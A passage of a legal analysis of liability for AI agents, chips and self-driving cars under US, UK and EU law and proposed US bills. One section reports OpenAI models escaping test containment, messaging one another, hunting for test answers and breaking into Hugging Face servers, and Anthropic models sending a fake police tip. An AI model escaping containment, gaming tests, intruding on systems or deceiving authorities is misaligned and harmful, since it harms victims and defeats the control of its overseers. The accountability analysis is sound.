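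The rule varies by state. California's jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, follows section 5 closely. Ohio also holds a supplier liable if it assembles the finished product, according to Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*. Results can be hard to predict, and Fischer (2002), a law professor, observed that the cases on component suppliers often look confused and contradictory on the surface. None of the cases above is about a processor, so applying them to chips involves some guesswork.

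### Three chip sales

The first case is a standard server processor, such as an Intel Xeon, which thousands of companies buy for databases, websites and AI agents. Intel is in much the same position as Toshiba, since its processor carries out whatever commands it receives. Publishing a general reference design for a server, as Arm plans to do, would probably not change this, because Toshiba's manual also contained diagrams. Intel's position might change if it sent engineers to redesign one customer's servers around the chip.

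The seller of a standard processor is still liable for defects in the chip itself, and such defects do occur. *Cores that don't count* (2021), by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reports that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes calculated wrongly without any error message. But the physiotherapist would have trouble proving that such a core had caused her loss, because the error might never happen again.

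A chip designer takes on more legal risk when it develops a processor together with its customer, as Arm did with Meta. In principle, the designer can be held liable if it helps to shape the finished product, but not if it merely builds what the customer orders. Real collaborations usually involve some of both, so the lawyers in a dispute would argue over the designer's role, using emails and meeting notes as evidence. A designer that did help to shape the product is still liable only if the integration of the chip made the product defective.

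Suppose a chip designer and a robotaxi company decide together to save power by leaving out a second processor that would have checked the first one's results. If a miscalculation then disables the brakes, their decision caused the crash, and the chip designer faces liability. Their collaboration is irrelevant, however, if the robotaxi's software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Most complaints about AI agents, including the physiotherapist's, are of this second kind.

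Of the three, a chip sold with its own driving or agent software carries the greatest liability risk for its seller. Because the component includes the program that makes the decisions, a plaintiff can argue that it is defective if the program fails to recognise a pedestrian, without proving that the seller helped integrate it into the car. The seller will usually also have adjusted the software to the customer's cameras and brakes, so the plaintiff can argue that it did help. After the Tempe crash, Nvidia could point out that Uber had written its own driving software, a defence that would not have been available to a company that had supplied both the chip and the software.

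Mobileye sold Tesla the EyeQ3, a chip with software. Its public statements suggest it would have argued in court that a braking system described as preventing rear-end collisions is not obviously defective if it misses a crossing lorry, and that Tesla, an expert buyer, knew the limits. Mobileye's work on Autopilot's steering would have counted against it. I suspect it would have won on the crossing lorry and lost if the car had driven into the back of a van, but no court decided either question. Clear written limits therefore protect the seller of a chip with software, provided that its advertising doesn't contradict them.

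In cases involving agents, the seller has two further defences. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and product liability generally doesn't cover purely economic losses. The physiotherapist could therefore fail even against a chip designer whose own software deleted her files. The rule may also expose a company that adds safety software to its chips to more legal risk than a rival that sells the bare chip.

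### Britain names one company in advance

Under American law, courts decide after an accident which companies contributed to it and how much. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead requires a responsible company to be named before the car drives itself. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet that standard. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence for the job, and its name appears in a public register.

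Under Great Britain's scheme, the company named as responsible for a self-driving car will in practice usually be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. Chip designers have no separate role in the scheme, though one that also wrote the driving software could be the named company. The named company can't escape a sanction by blaming its chip supplier, so it has to choose suppliers carefully and rely on its contracts with them to recover its losses if a part fails.

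The person in the driving seat gets more protection than Vasquez had. While the system is driving, this "user-in-charge" commits no offence through the way the car drives. They must stay awake and take over when the car asks, and the car must cope safely if they don't. A car that needs nobody in the driving seat must also have a licensed operator, who watches for problems during the journey. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) expects some companies to be responsible for both the driving and the supervision. Where two companies split these roles, a victim's lawyers may still have to work out whether bad driving or bad supervision caused a crash, but they will know which company held each role.

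An earlier Act, from 2018, covers compensation. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the vehicle's producer under product liability law. Under this Act, Angulo would not have had to prove anything about Tesla's design to get paid. Companies that can afford a legal dispute would have argued later among themselves about the software, chips and warnings.

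Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. As of December 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Part of the scheme | State of implementation |
|---|---|
| Authorisation of vehicles and the named company | Not in force; the law firm CMS expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027 |
| Safety principles for judging vehicles | Draft published in June 2026; consultation closed on September 9 |
| Permits for driverless taxis and buses | In force since May 15, 2026 |
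| Limits on words such as "self-driving" in marketing | Start on January 7, 2027 |

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the dates in the last two rows, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the forecast for the full scheme. The marketing rules address the kind of complaint Shashua made about Tesla. Companies will not be allowed to advertise a car to British customers as "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has approved it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" isn't on the list of restricted words, but the Act also contains a wider offence of misleading people about whether a car can drive itself.

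London's first robotaxi service shows how far practice is behind the Act. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers on September 3, 2026, under the ordinary licence for private hire cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a human driver therefore sits behind the wheel and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. For now, that driver's job is much the same as Vasquez's. When the service began, no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. In October, no European city had a fully driverless passenger service, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

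### From cars to software agents

The biggest legal difference is physical injury. Herzberg and Benavides died, whereas the physiotherapist lost records, so she could lose on facts that would win Angulo's case. But if she injures a patient because the missing records would have told her about his recent spinal surgery, he could sue for physical injury, although his lawyers would have to trace it back through her to the agent.

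In Britain, a regulator also has to certify that a car model meets technical standards before anyone can sell it, a process called type approval. American carmakers certify their own cars. No regulator certifies an agent before a small business uses it, and it's hard to see what the test would be. Under the 2024 Act, a car is judged by the places and conditions in which it will drive itself. A similar test could work for an agent that only matches invoices to payments in one accounting program. But the bookkeepers' agent can open any file in any account they connect to it, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

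A car has one company that chose the parts, assembled them and sold the result under its name. The component-parts rule depends on such a company, because it excuses the supplier when someone better placed is responsible for the whole. In the Toshiba case, that was the aluminium plant, which had electricians and control over its own design. With agents, the last company to put the pieces together may be the deployer, as it was when the bookkeepers connected the agent to the storage account. If the chip designer, the model developer and the storage company could each call themselves suppliers of sound parts, responsibility for the whole system would fall on the four bookkeepers, who cannot test any of it.

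I think this is the weakest point in applying the rule to agents, and the British approach suggests a remedy. A legislature could require whoever sells an agent under its own name to answer for how the agent behaves, as the named company does for a car. This would be new law, and it would leave gaps. A business that downloads a free model and connects it to its own tools has no seller to name, so the business would have to answer for the agent. But the law would cover the bookkeepers, who bought a finished service, and it would spare the physiotherapist from investigating the supply chain. The chip designer would not be responsible unless its part failed or it also sold the agent.

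Other features of car law would transfer more easily. International guidelines for self-driving cars call for a record of when the system switched on, asked a human to take over and detected a collision. An agent's log could similarly record each instruction, permission and deletion, and storing it costs very little. Making an insurer pay the victim first could also work, although insurers would need some idea of how often agents cause losses, whereas for cars they have a century of accident statistics.

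The problem of the inattentive human carries over best from cars to AI agents. Vasquez was looking towards a phone, McGee was searching for one, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when it appeared among routine ones. A law that holds the human monitor responsible for everything punishes people for failing at a task that most people do badly. The British Act instead requires the car to stop safely when nobody takes over. An agent could follow the same rule and treat silence as a refusal. It would then have asked at three in the morning whether to delete the physiotherapist's records, received no reply and left them in place until Monday.

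## European law on defective parts and AI suppliers

Two European Union laws assign responsibility to companies in an AI supply chain. The Product Liability Directive determines which companies must compensate people harmed by a defective product. The AI Act sets duties for companies that build and use AI systems, and regulators enforce those duties with fines, which don't go to victims.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies first supply in the EU after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start one day earlier, and the consolidated text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes that correction. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but many AI agents will soon come under the new ones, because an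 agent that its developer changes substantially through an update counts as a new product from that moment.

### Products, defects and losses

Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in somebody else's data centre, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The developer of the bookkeepers' agent could therefore be liable for a defect even if nobody proves the developer was careless. Free software published outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

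A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings alone. Courts should also expect some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A bookkeeper who approves a dangerous deletion after two hundred harmless prompts seems to have made a similar lapse. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, even if nobody programmed it.

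The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even part of the time. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves, although an injured person can recover lost income.

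The physiotherapist would get nothing for her treatment records, because she kept them for work. If the account had also held the only copies of her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. A patient she injured because the records were gone would have a better claim, since the directive covers physical injury.

### The part and the whole

If a defective component makes a product defective, the manufacturers of the component and the product are both liable, provided that the product's manufacturer installed the component or agreed to its use. A company such as TSMC that makes a chip in its factory is a manufacturer, and so is the chip's designer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product made or sells it under their own name. When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most large chip designers are, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised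 representative in the EU.

A cloud or other digital service can also be a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer supplied it or agreed to it. An example is the voice service an owner uses to give a robot orders. The directive doesn't otherwise cover services, and ordinary internet access doesn't count as a component.

The manufacturer of a defective component escapes liability if it proves that the finished product's defect comes from the product's design, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. The result is often the same as under the American component-parts rule, but the directive has no test of substantial participation. If a chip designer helped a customer develop a robot, that help would not make it liable as a component maker for a sound chip. A victim might still argue that the help made the designer one of the robot's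 manufacturers.

The law is less clear for a company that only licenses processor designs, as Arm did for most of its history. Under the directive, a digital file is a product if it contains the information that lets machines make a physical object, but source code alone is not. A licensed design that the customer must still turn into a factory-ready layout looks closer to source code, but the directive is too new for any court to have decided this.

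Companies usually aren't liable for defects that arise after the sale, unless the defect is in software they still control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a chip designer could fix a newly discovered security hole in its chips' built-in software but doesn't, and an intruder uses the hole to make a robot hurt someone. The designer can't defend itself on the grounds that nobody knew of the hole when it sold the chip. If it had issued the fix and the robot's owner had failed to install it, the designer would have a good defence.

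### Proving the case

A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone injured by an AI system seldom has the expertise or the documents to do this, so the directive helps in four ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
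- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Failing to keep logs that the law requires can count as breaking such a rule.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely.

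A company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. In a case about AI, the claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

The presumptions help a victim more against the manufacturer of a whole product than against a chip designer. A victim who shows that a robot suddenly lurched has shown an obvious malfunction of the robot, but not whether the processor, the software or a loose cable caused it.

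### Adoption by member states

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments have to pass by December 9, 2026. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, and Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

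Late implementation matters because a victim generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A victim could sue the government for failing to implement the directive, but that is a slow way to recover medical costs.

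Even if every country passes its law on time, the laws will differ a little. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Developers of AI models may well try this defence, but Finland does not allow it. Finland and Sweden also plan wording that could make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumption for complex cases, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that.

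### A robot with two faults

Suppose Germany has adopted its law and that in 2028 a home robot in Hanover is carrying laundry upstairs. Its processor miscalculates the distance to a visitor, a self-employed roofer. The robot's motion software should detect that the figure conflicts with another sensor's reading and stop the robot, but it doesn't, and the robot knocks him down the stairs. He can never work on a roof again. His loss is €300,000, made up of €70,000 for treatment and care, €190,000 in lost income and €40,000 for pain and suffering.

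The roofer can sue the robot maker, the chip designer and the software company, together or separately. If the chip's fault arose in manufacturing, he can also sue the factory. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if he cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of his request. He could sue the robot's owner only under other laws, such as those covering carelessness.

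Under the directive, liability is joint and several, so the roofer can demand the full €300,000 from any of the three companies. The robot maker is the obvious choice because it is liable for its suppliers' defective parts as well as its own work, so the roofer doesn't have to work out which part failed. The maker could reduce the amount only if the roofer himself was careless, not by showing that the owner carelessly left the robot running near the stairs.

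Under the directive, a carmaker whose defective car contributed to the *Benavides* crash would owe the victims all of their compensation, whereas Tesla owed only its own share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Having paid the roofer, the robot maker can seek contributions from the other two companies. The directive leaves their shares to national law, and German product liability law bases them mainly on how far each company caused the damage. Suppose a court assigns 50% to the chip designer, 30% to the software company and 20% to the robot maker, which tested the robot too little. The robot maker then recovers €240,000 and bears €60,000 itself. The final shares could also turn out quite differently:

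| Situation | Robot maker bears | Chip designer bears | Software company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts faulty, everyone can pay | €60,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 |
| Both parts faulty, software company bankrupt | about €86,000 | about €214,000 | €0 |
| Both parts faulty, robot maker has waived its claim against a small software company | €150,000 | €150,000 | €0 |
| Chip worked as specified | €120,000 | €0 | €180,000 |

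If one company is bankrupt, German law makes the solvent companies cover its share, and the table assumes they do so in proportion to their own shares. The waiver is a concession to software companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest finances. The robot maker can agree not to seek a contribution from such a company, but the roofer could still sue that company for the full damages.

Chip designers may also try to cap their share of compensation by contract, for example at the price of the chips. The directive bans only limits on what a company owes the victim, so national law determines whether such a cap is enforceable between businesses. If it is, the robot maker could pay most of the compensation for damage caused mainly by a defective chip.

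In a variant of this case, the chip never miscalculated. Its data sheet included a warning that it would slow down above 85°C, but the robot maker sealed it in a case without a vent. The chip slowed as specified, the distance reading arrived late, and the software used it anyway. Since the chip wasn't defective, its designer owes the roofer nothing, and the other companies have no claim against the designer for a contribution under the directive. If a court presumed a defect in the chip, the designer could rebut this with the data sheet and the temperature log. The roofer still receives €300,000, which the software company and the robot maker share, still in a ratio of three to two, as shown in the last row of the table.

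A chip can meet its specification and still be defective. If a designer sold a processor for home robots and its own data sheet allowed frequent undetected errors, a court could decide that the public was entitled to expect something safer. The designer would have a stronger defence if the robot maker had written the specification and following it had caused the danger.

### Duties under the AI Act

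The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as the bookkeepers do. The definition excludes personal use outside work, as Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows, so the owner of the home robot is not a deployer.

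The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI on which the safety of certain regulated products depends and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. Providers must manage the risks, test the system, document how it works, build in logging and show that it meets the requirements before they sell it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it becomes dangerous.

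Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they need to know that humans tend to trust machines too much. Deployers must give this job to people with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every step, because the amount of supervision depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An agent could probably sort job applications overnight if somebody checked the results before anyone received a rejection. If the agent sent the rejections while all the staff were asleep, the firm would have difficulty showing that its oversight was effective.

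The bookkeepers' agent probably isn't high-risk, since tidying up files is not a listed use. It would become high-risk if it were used to choose between job applicants. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which the high-risk rules also cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules just by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

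Under Article 25, a business that makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then share documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. This addresses the problem of developers knowing about failures that their customers do not. However, the original provider does not have to help if it clearly ruled out high-risk use, so it may be able to keep that knowledge private by adding a sentence to its terms.

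The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
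| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

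### Is a processor a component under the AI Act?

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list and made violations punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

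The Act doesn't define "component" and doesn't mention processors in this article. In ordinary language, a processor is a component of the machine it runs in. The *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list processing units among the hardware components that enable an AI system to function. But the European Commission wrote that passage to explain why an AI system is "machine-based", not to decide which suppliers have duties.

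The Act's recitals provide evidence for the other side, since their examples of what suppliers contribute concern training, testing and evaluating models and integrating them into software. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE interprets the article as covering any third party whose components, including models, go into a high-risk system. CERRE says the purpose is to ensure that providers who depend on outside suppliers can fully comply.

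Given that purpose, it would make sense to treat the processor in a high-risk medical device as a component and to state in the agreement how often it makes undetected errors. The device's maker may need that information because the Act requires the device to be accurate and robust. For a standard server chip, the published data sheet may contain everything the provider needs, so the agreement could be short. A provider that rents computing power usually has no contract with the chip designer and would make its agreement with the platform operator, which supplies a service.

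The Commission could settle the question in its guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain. It planned to develop them during 2026, according to the Commission list reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

Article 25(4) may not apply to the chip in the home robot, whatever "component" means. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into a category to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2, 2028. The provisions it must carry over include those on human oversight and logging, but not Article 25. If the robot counts as machinery, its maker may have no duty under the AI Act to sign such an agreement with the chip designer. The maker would still be wise to get one, since it could owe an injured visitor €300,000 for a fault in the chip.

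### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal covered any kind of loss that national law already compensated in such claims, including losses outside the Product Liability Directive. It mainly targeted providers and users of AI systems, so it would have changed little for chip designers.

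The Commission announced in its work programme of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no "foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the governments. It completed the withdrawal that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that a directive would have let countries apply the rules differently. Critics thought the proposal was premature before the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had taken effect.

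Axel Voss, the German member steering the proposal through the Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and argued that legal uncertainty would benefit large technology companies. Consumer and civil rights groups objected that victims would struggle to prove fault in systems they could not inspect. Virkkunen's argument about national differences is weak, because without any directive all of those differences remain. The lack of political agreement is a better reason. It explains why the proposal failed, but it does not show that the Product Liability Directive is enough.

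The gap is clearest for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system. The Product Liability Directive gives her no claim for discrimination alone, whereas the withdrawn proposal could have helped her obtain evidence and prove what caused the rejection. The proposal would have done less for the physiotherapist. Her bookkeepers' agent was probably not high-risk, so she could not have used the disclosure rule, and national law would still have decided whether her kind of loss could be compensated. French law compensates purely financial losses from carelessness fairly readily, while German law usually doesn't, so she would probably have a better chance in Lyon than in Hanover.

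## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the US liability bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the two European laws, so people there who suffer a loss because of an AI agent rely mainly on state law. Congress began to seriously debate liability for agents in 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

The best-documented break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company confined the models to isolated virtual computers but gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models reached the internet through a flaw in another company's software, left one another unauthorised messages, and searched outside systems for the test's answers. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face,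 which hosts AI models and data sets for developers, and took some private data. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity on July 19. The company connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its own role on July 21.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). At a Senate hearing on September 30, Republican chairman Josh Hawley listed recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and several companies and universities (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

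### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack, and called it a "warning shot". It also said that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It has admitted causing the intrusion and taken on the duty to prevent another, but this falls short of accepting legal liability.

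Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the statement OpenAI (2026) published on July 21. Four days later he wrote that he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This request is the closest thing to a public demand for compensation.

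OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings, and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

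No one seems to have blamed the suppliers of chips or computing power. OpenAI attributed the break-in to its own training, testing and containment, and reported the software flaw to the vendor. Its agents had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI, but OpenAI did not blame Modal. People mostly discussed computing power as a remedy. Delangue wanted computing power for defence, and at the hearing Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested that the government shift it away from automated AI research.

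### A hacking law that requires intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to people who knowingly or intentionally get into computers without permission. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made this point about OpenAI in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that hacking a website breaks the law only if the hacker does it knowingly. OpenAI's staff had told the models to solve exercises, not to attack Hugging Face.

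One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, prosecutors would have had strong evidence against the employee and possibly against the company. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI system, and it is far from clear that the system's reasoning counts as its owner's knowledge.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc). His claim is most convincing for criminal law. In civil law, negligence requires no intent, and Hugging Face would have a respectable case against OpenAI, which was deliberately testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards after some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet.

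Civil liability has a gap when nobody was careless. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's booking system even though its developer tested it thoroughly and a business supervised it sensibly. Because nobody intended the break-in or failed to take reasonable care, the hospital bears the loss itself unless it can prove a defect and persuade a court that the agent is a product. If the loss is purely financial, the hospital may get nothing even if somebody was careless.

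Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support some civil cases. He still recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident leads to death or serious injury, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law.

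The second suggestion would require careful drafting. The hacking law already allows certain victims to sue, but since 2001 it has barred claims under it for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, software or firmware. Congress would have to relax this bar for AI agents. It could do so while keeping the bar on hardware claims, which would still protect a chip designer whose weak security feature had let an agent through.

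### The administration's case for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new regulation. On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

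Ohm's testimony somewhat supports this position, since he praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for adapting to new technology. But Bessent's sentence is more accurate as a goal than as a description of current law, under which creators often aren't liable if they took reasonable care or if the loss is only financial. The common law also adapts slowly. The *Benavides* case is still on appeal more than seven years after the crash.

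Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took a similar position in September. He said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, and cited civil and criminal liability over rogue agents (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). He wasn't calling for new regulation and described the current alarm about AI labs as a distraction. His position matches his defence of Nvidia after the Tempe crash. A chip designer benefits if liability stops at the labs, though that doesn't make him wrong. However, Nvidia would lose some of its largest customers if the labs closed.

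### What the bills would change

Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Victims would not have to prove carelessness on the last two grounds. The bill would also count unexpected behaviour as part of a system's design, so a developer could not excuse an agent's behaviour by saying that nobody had programmed it.

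The bill's definition of harm matters most to the physiotherapist because it includes financial injury. Her lost records could support a claim if she proved that the design was defective or careless. However, the definition of an AI system covers software that may work with hardware, so a chip alone doesn't qualify. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. That omission makes sense for software but would be strange in a law about chips.

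Hawley's newer bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the hacking law to make both developers and deployers, which it calls operators, criminally and civilly liable. According to 葉, a deployer would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions.

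Roll Call instead describes liability for "reckless" design. Recklessness means ignoring a risk one knows about, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care. The difference is important because the bill's sponsors want executives to face prison.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes the bill a strict liability proposal.

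The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, aims to prevent harm. It covers companies that offer very large AI models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model and cut off its users, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day, none of which would go to victims.

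The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced technology, has written a bill for state legislatures to copy. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. All the developers that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable.

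| Proposal | Who answers | Standard | Chip designers | Platform operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; in some cases the deployer | Negligence, broken promise or defect | Not named; a chip alone is not an AI system | Not named; may count as deployers if they run the model | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer and deployer | Lack of reasonable safeguards, or knowledge of the danger | Absent from press accounts | Absent from press accounts; at risk if they run the agent themselves | Announced in September 2026 |
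| CLAIM Act | Developer | Strict liability | Absent from press accounts | Absent from press accounts | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large company offering a model; fines only | Breach of shutdown or reporting duties | Outside it, unless they also offer a model | Covered if they offer a large model and earn enough from it | In the House since July 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Strict liability, catastrophes only | Exempt | Expressly exempt, with conditions | Model text for states, July 2026 |

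It is slightly unclear whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so. The federal proposals will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Several other bills address the security of agents but not compensation. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for deploying agents, including tamper-proof logs, and a bill by Senator Mark Warner would create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Another bill, by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

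### The bills and the Hugging Face break-in

Most of these proposals fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly. Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that the design was unsafe when the developer sold or distributed the system, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. The bill also gives individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, the right to sue, so Hugging Face would probably have no claim, although one of the bill's headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

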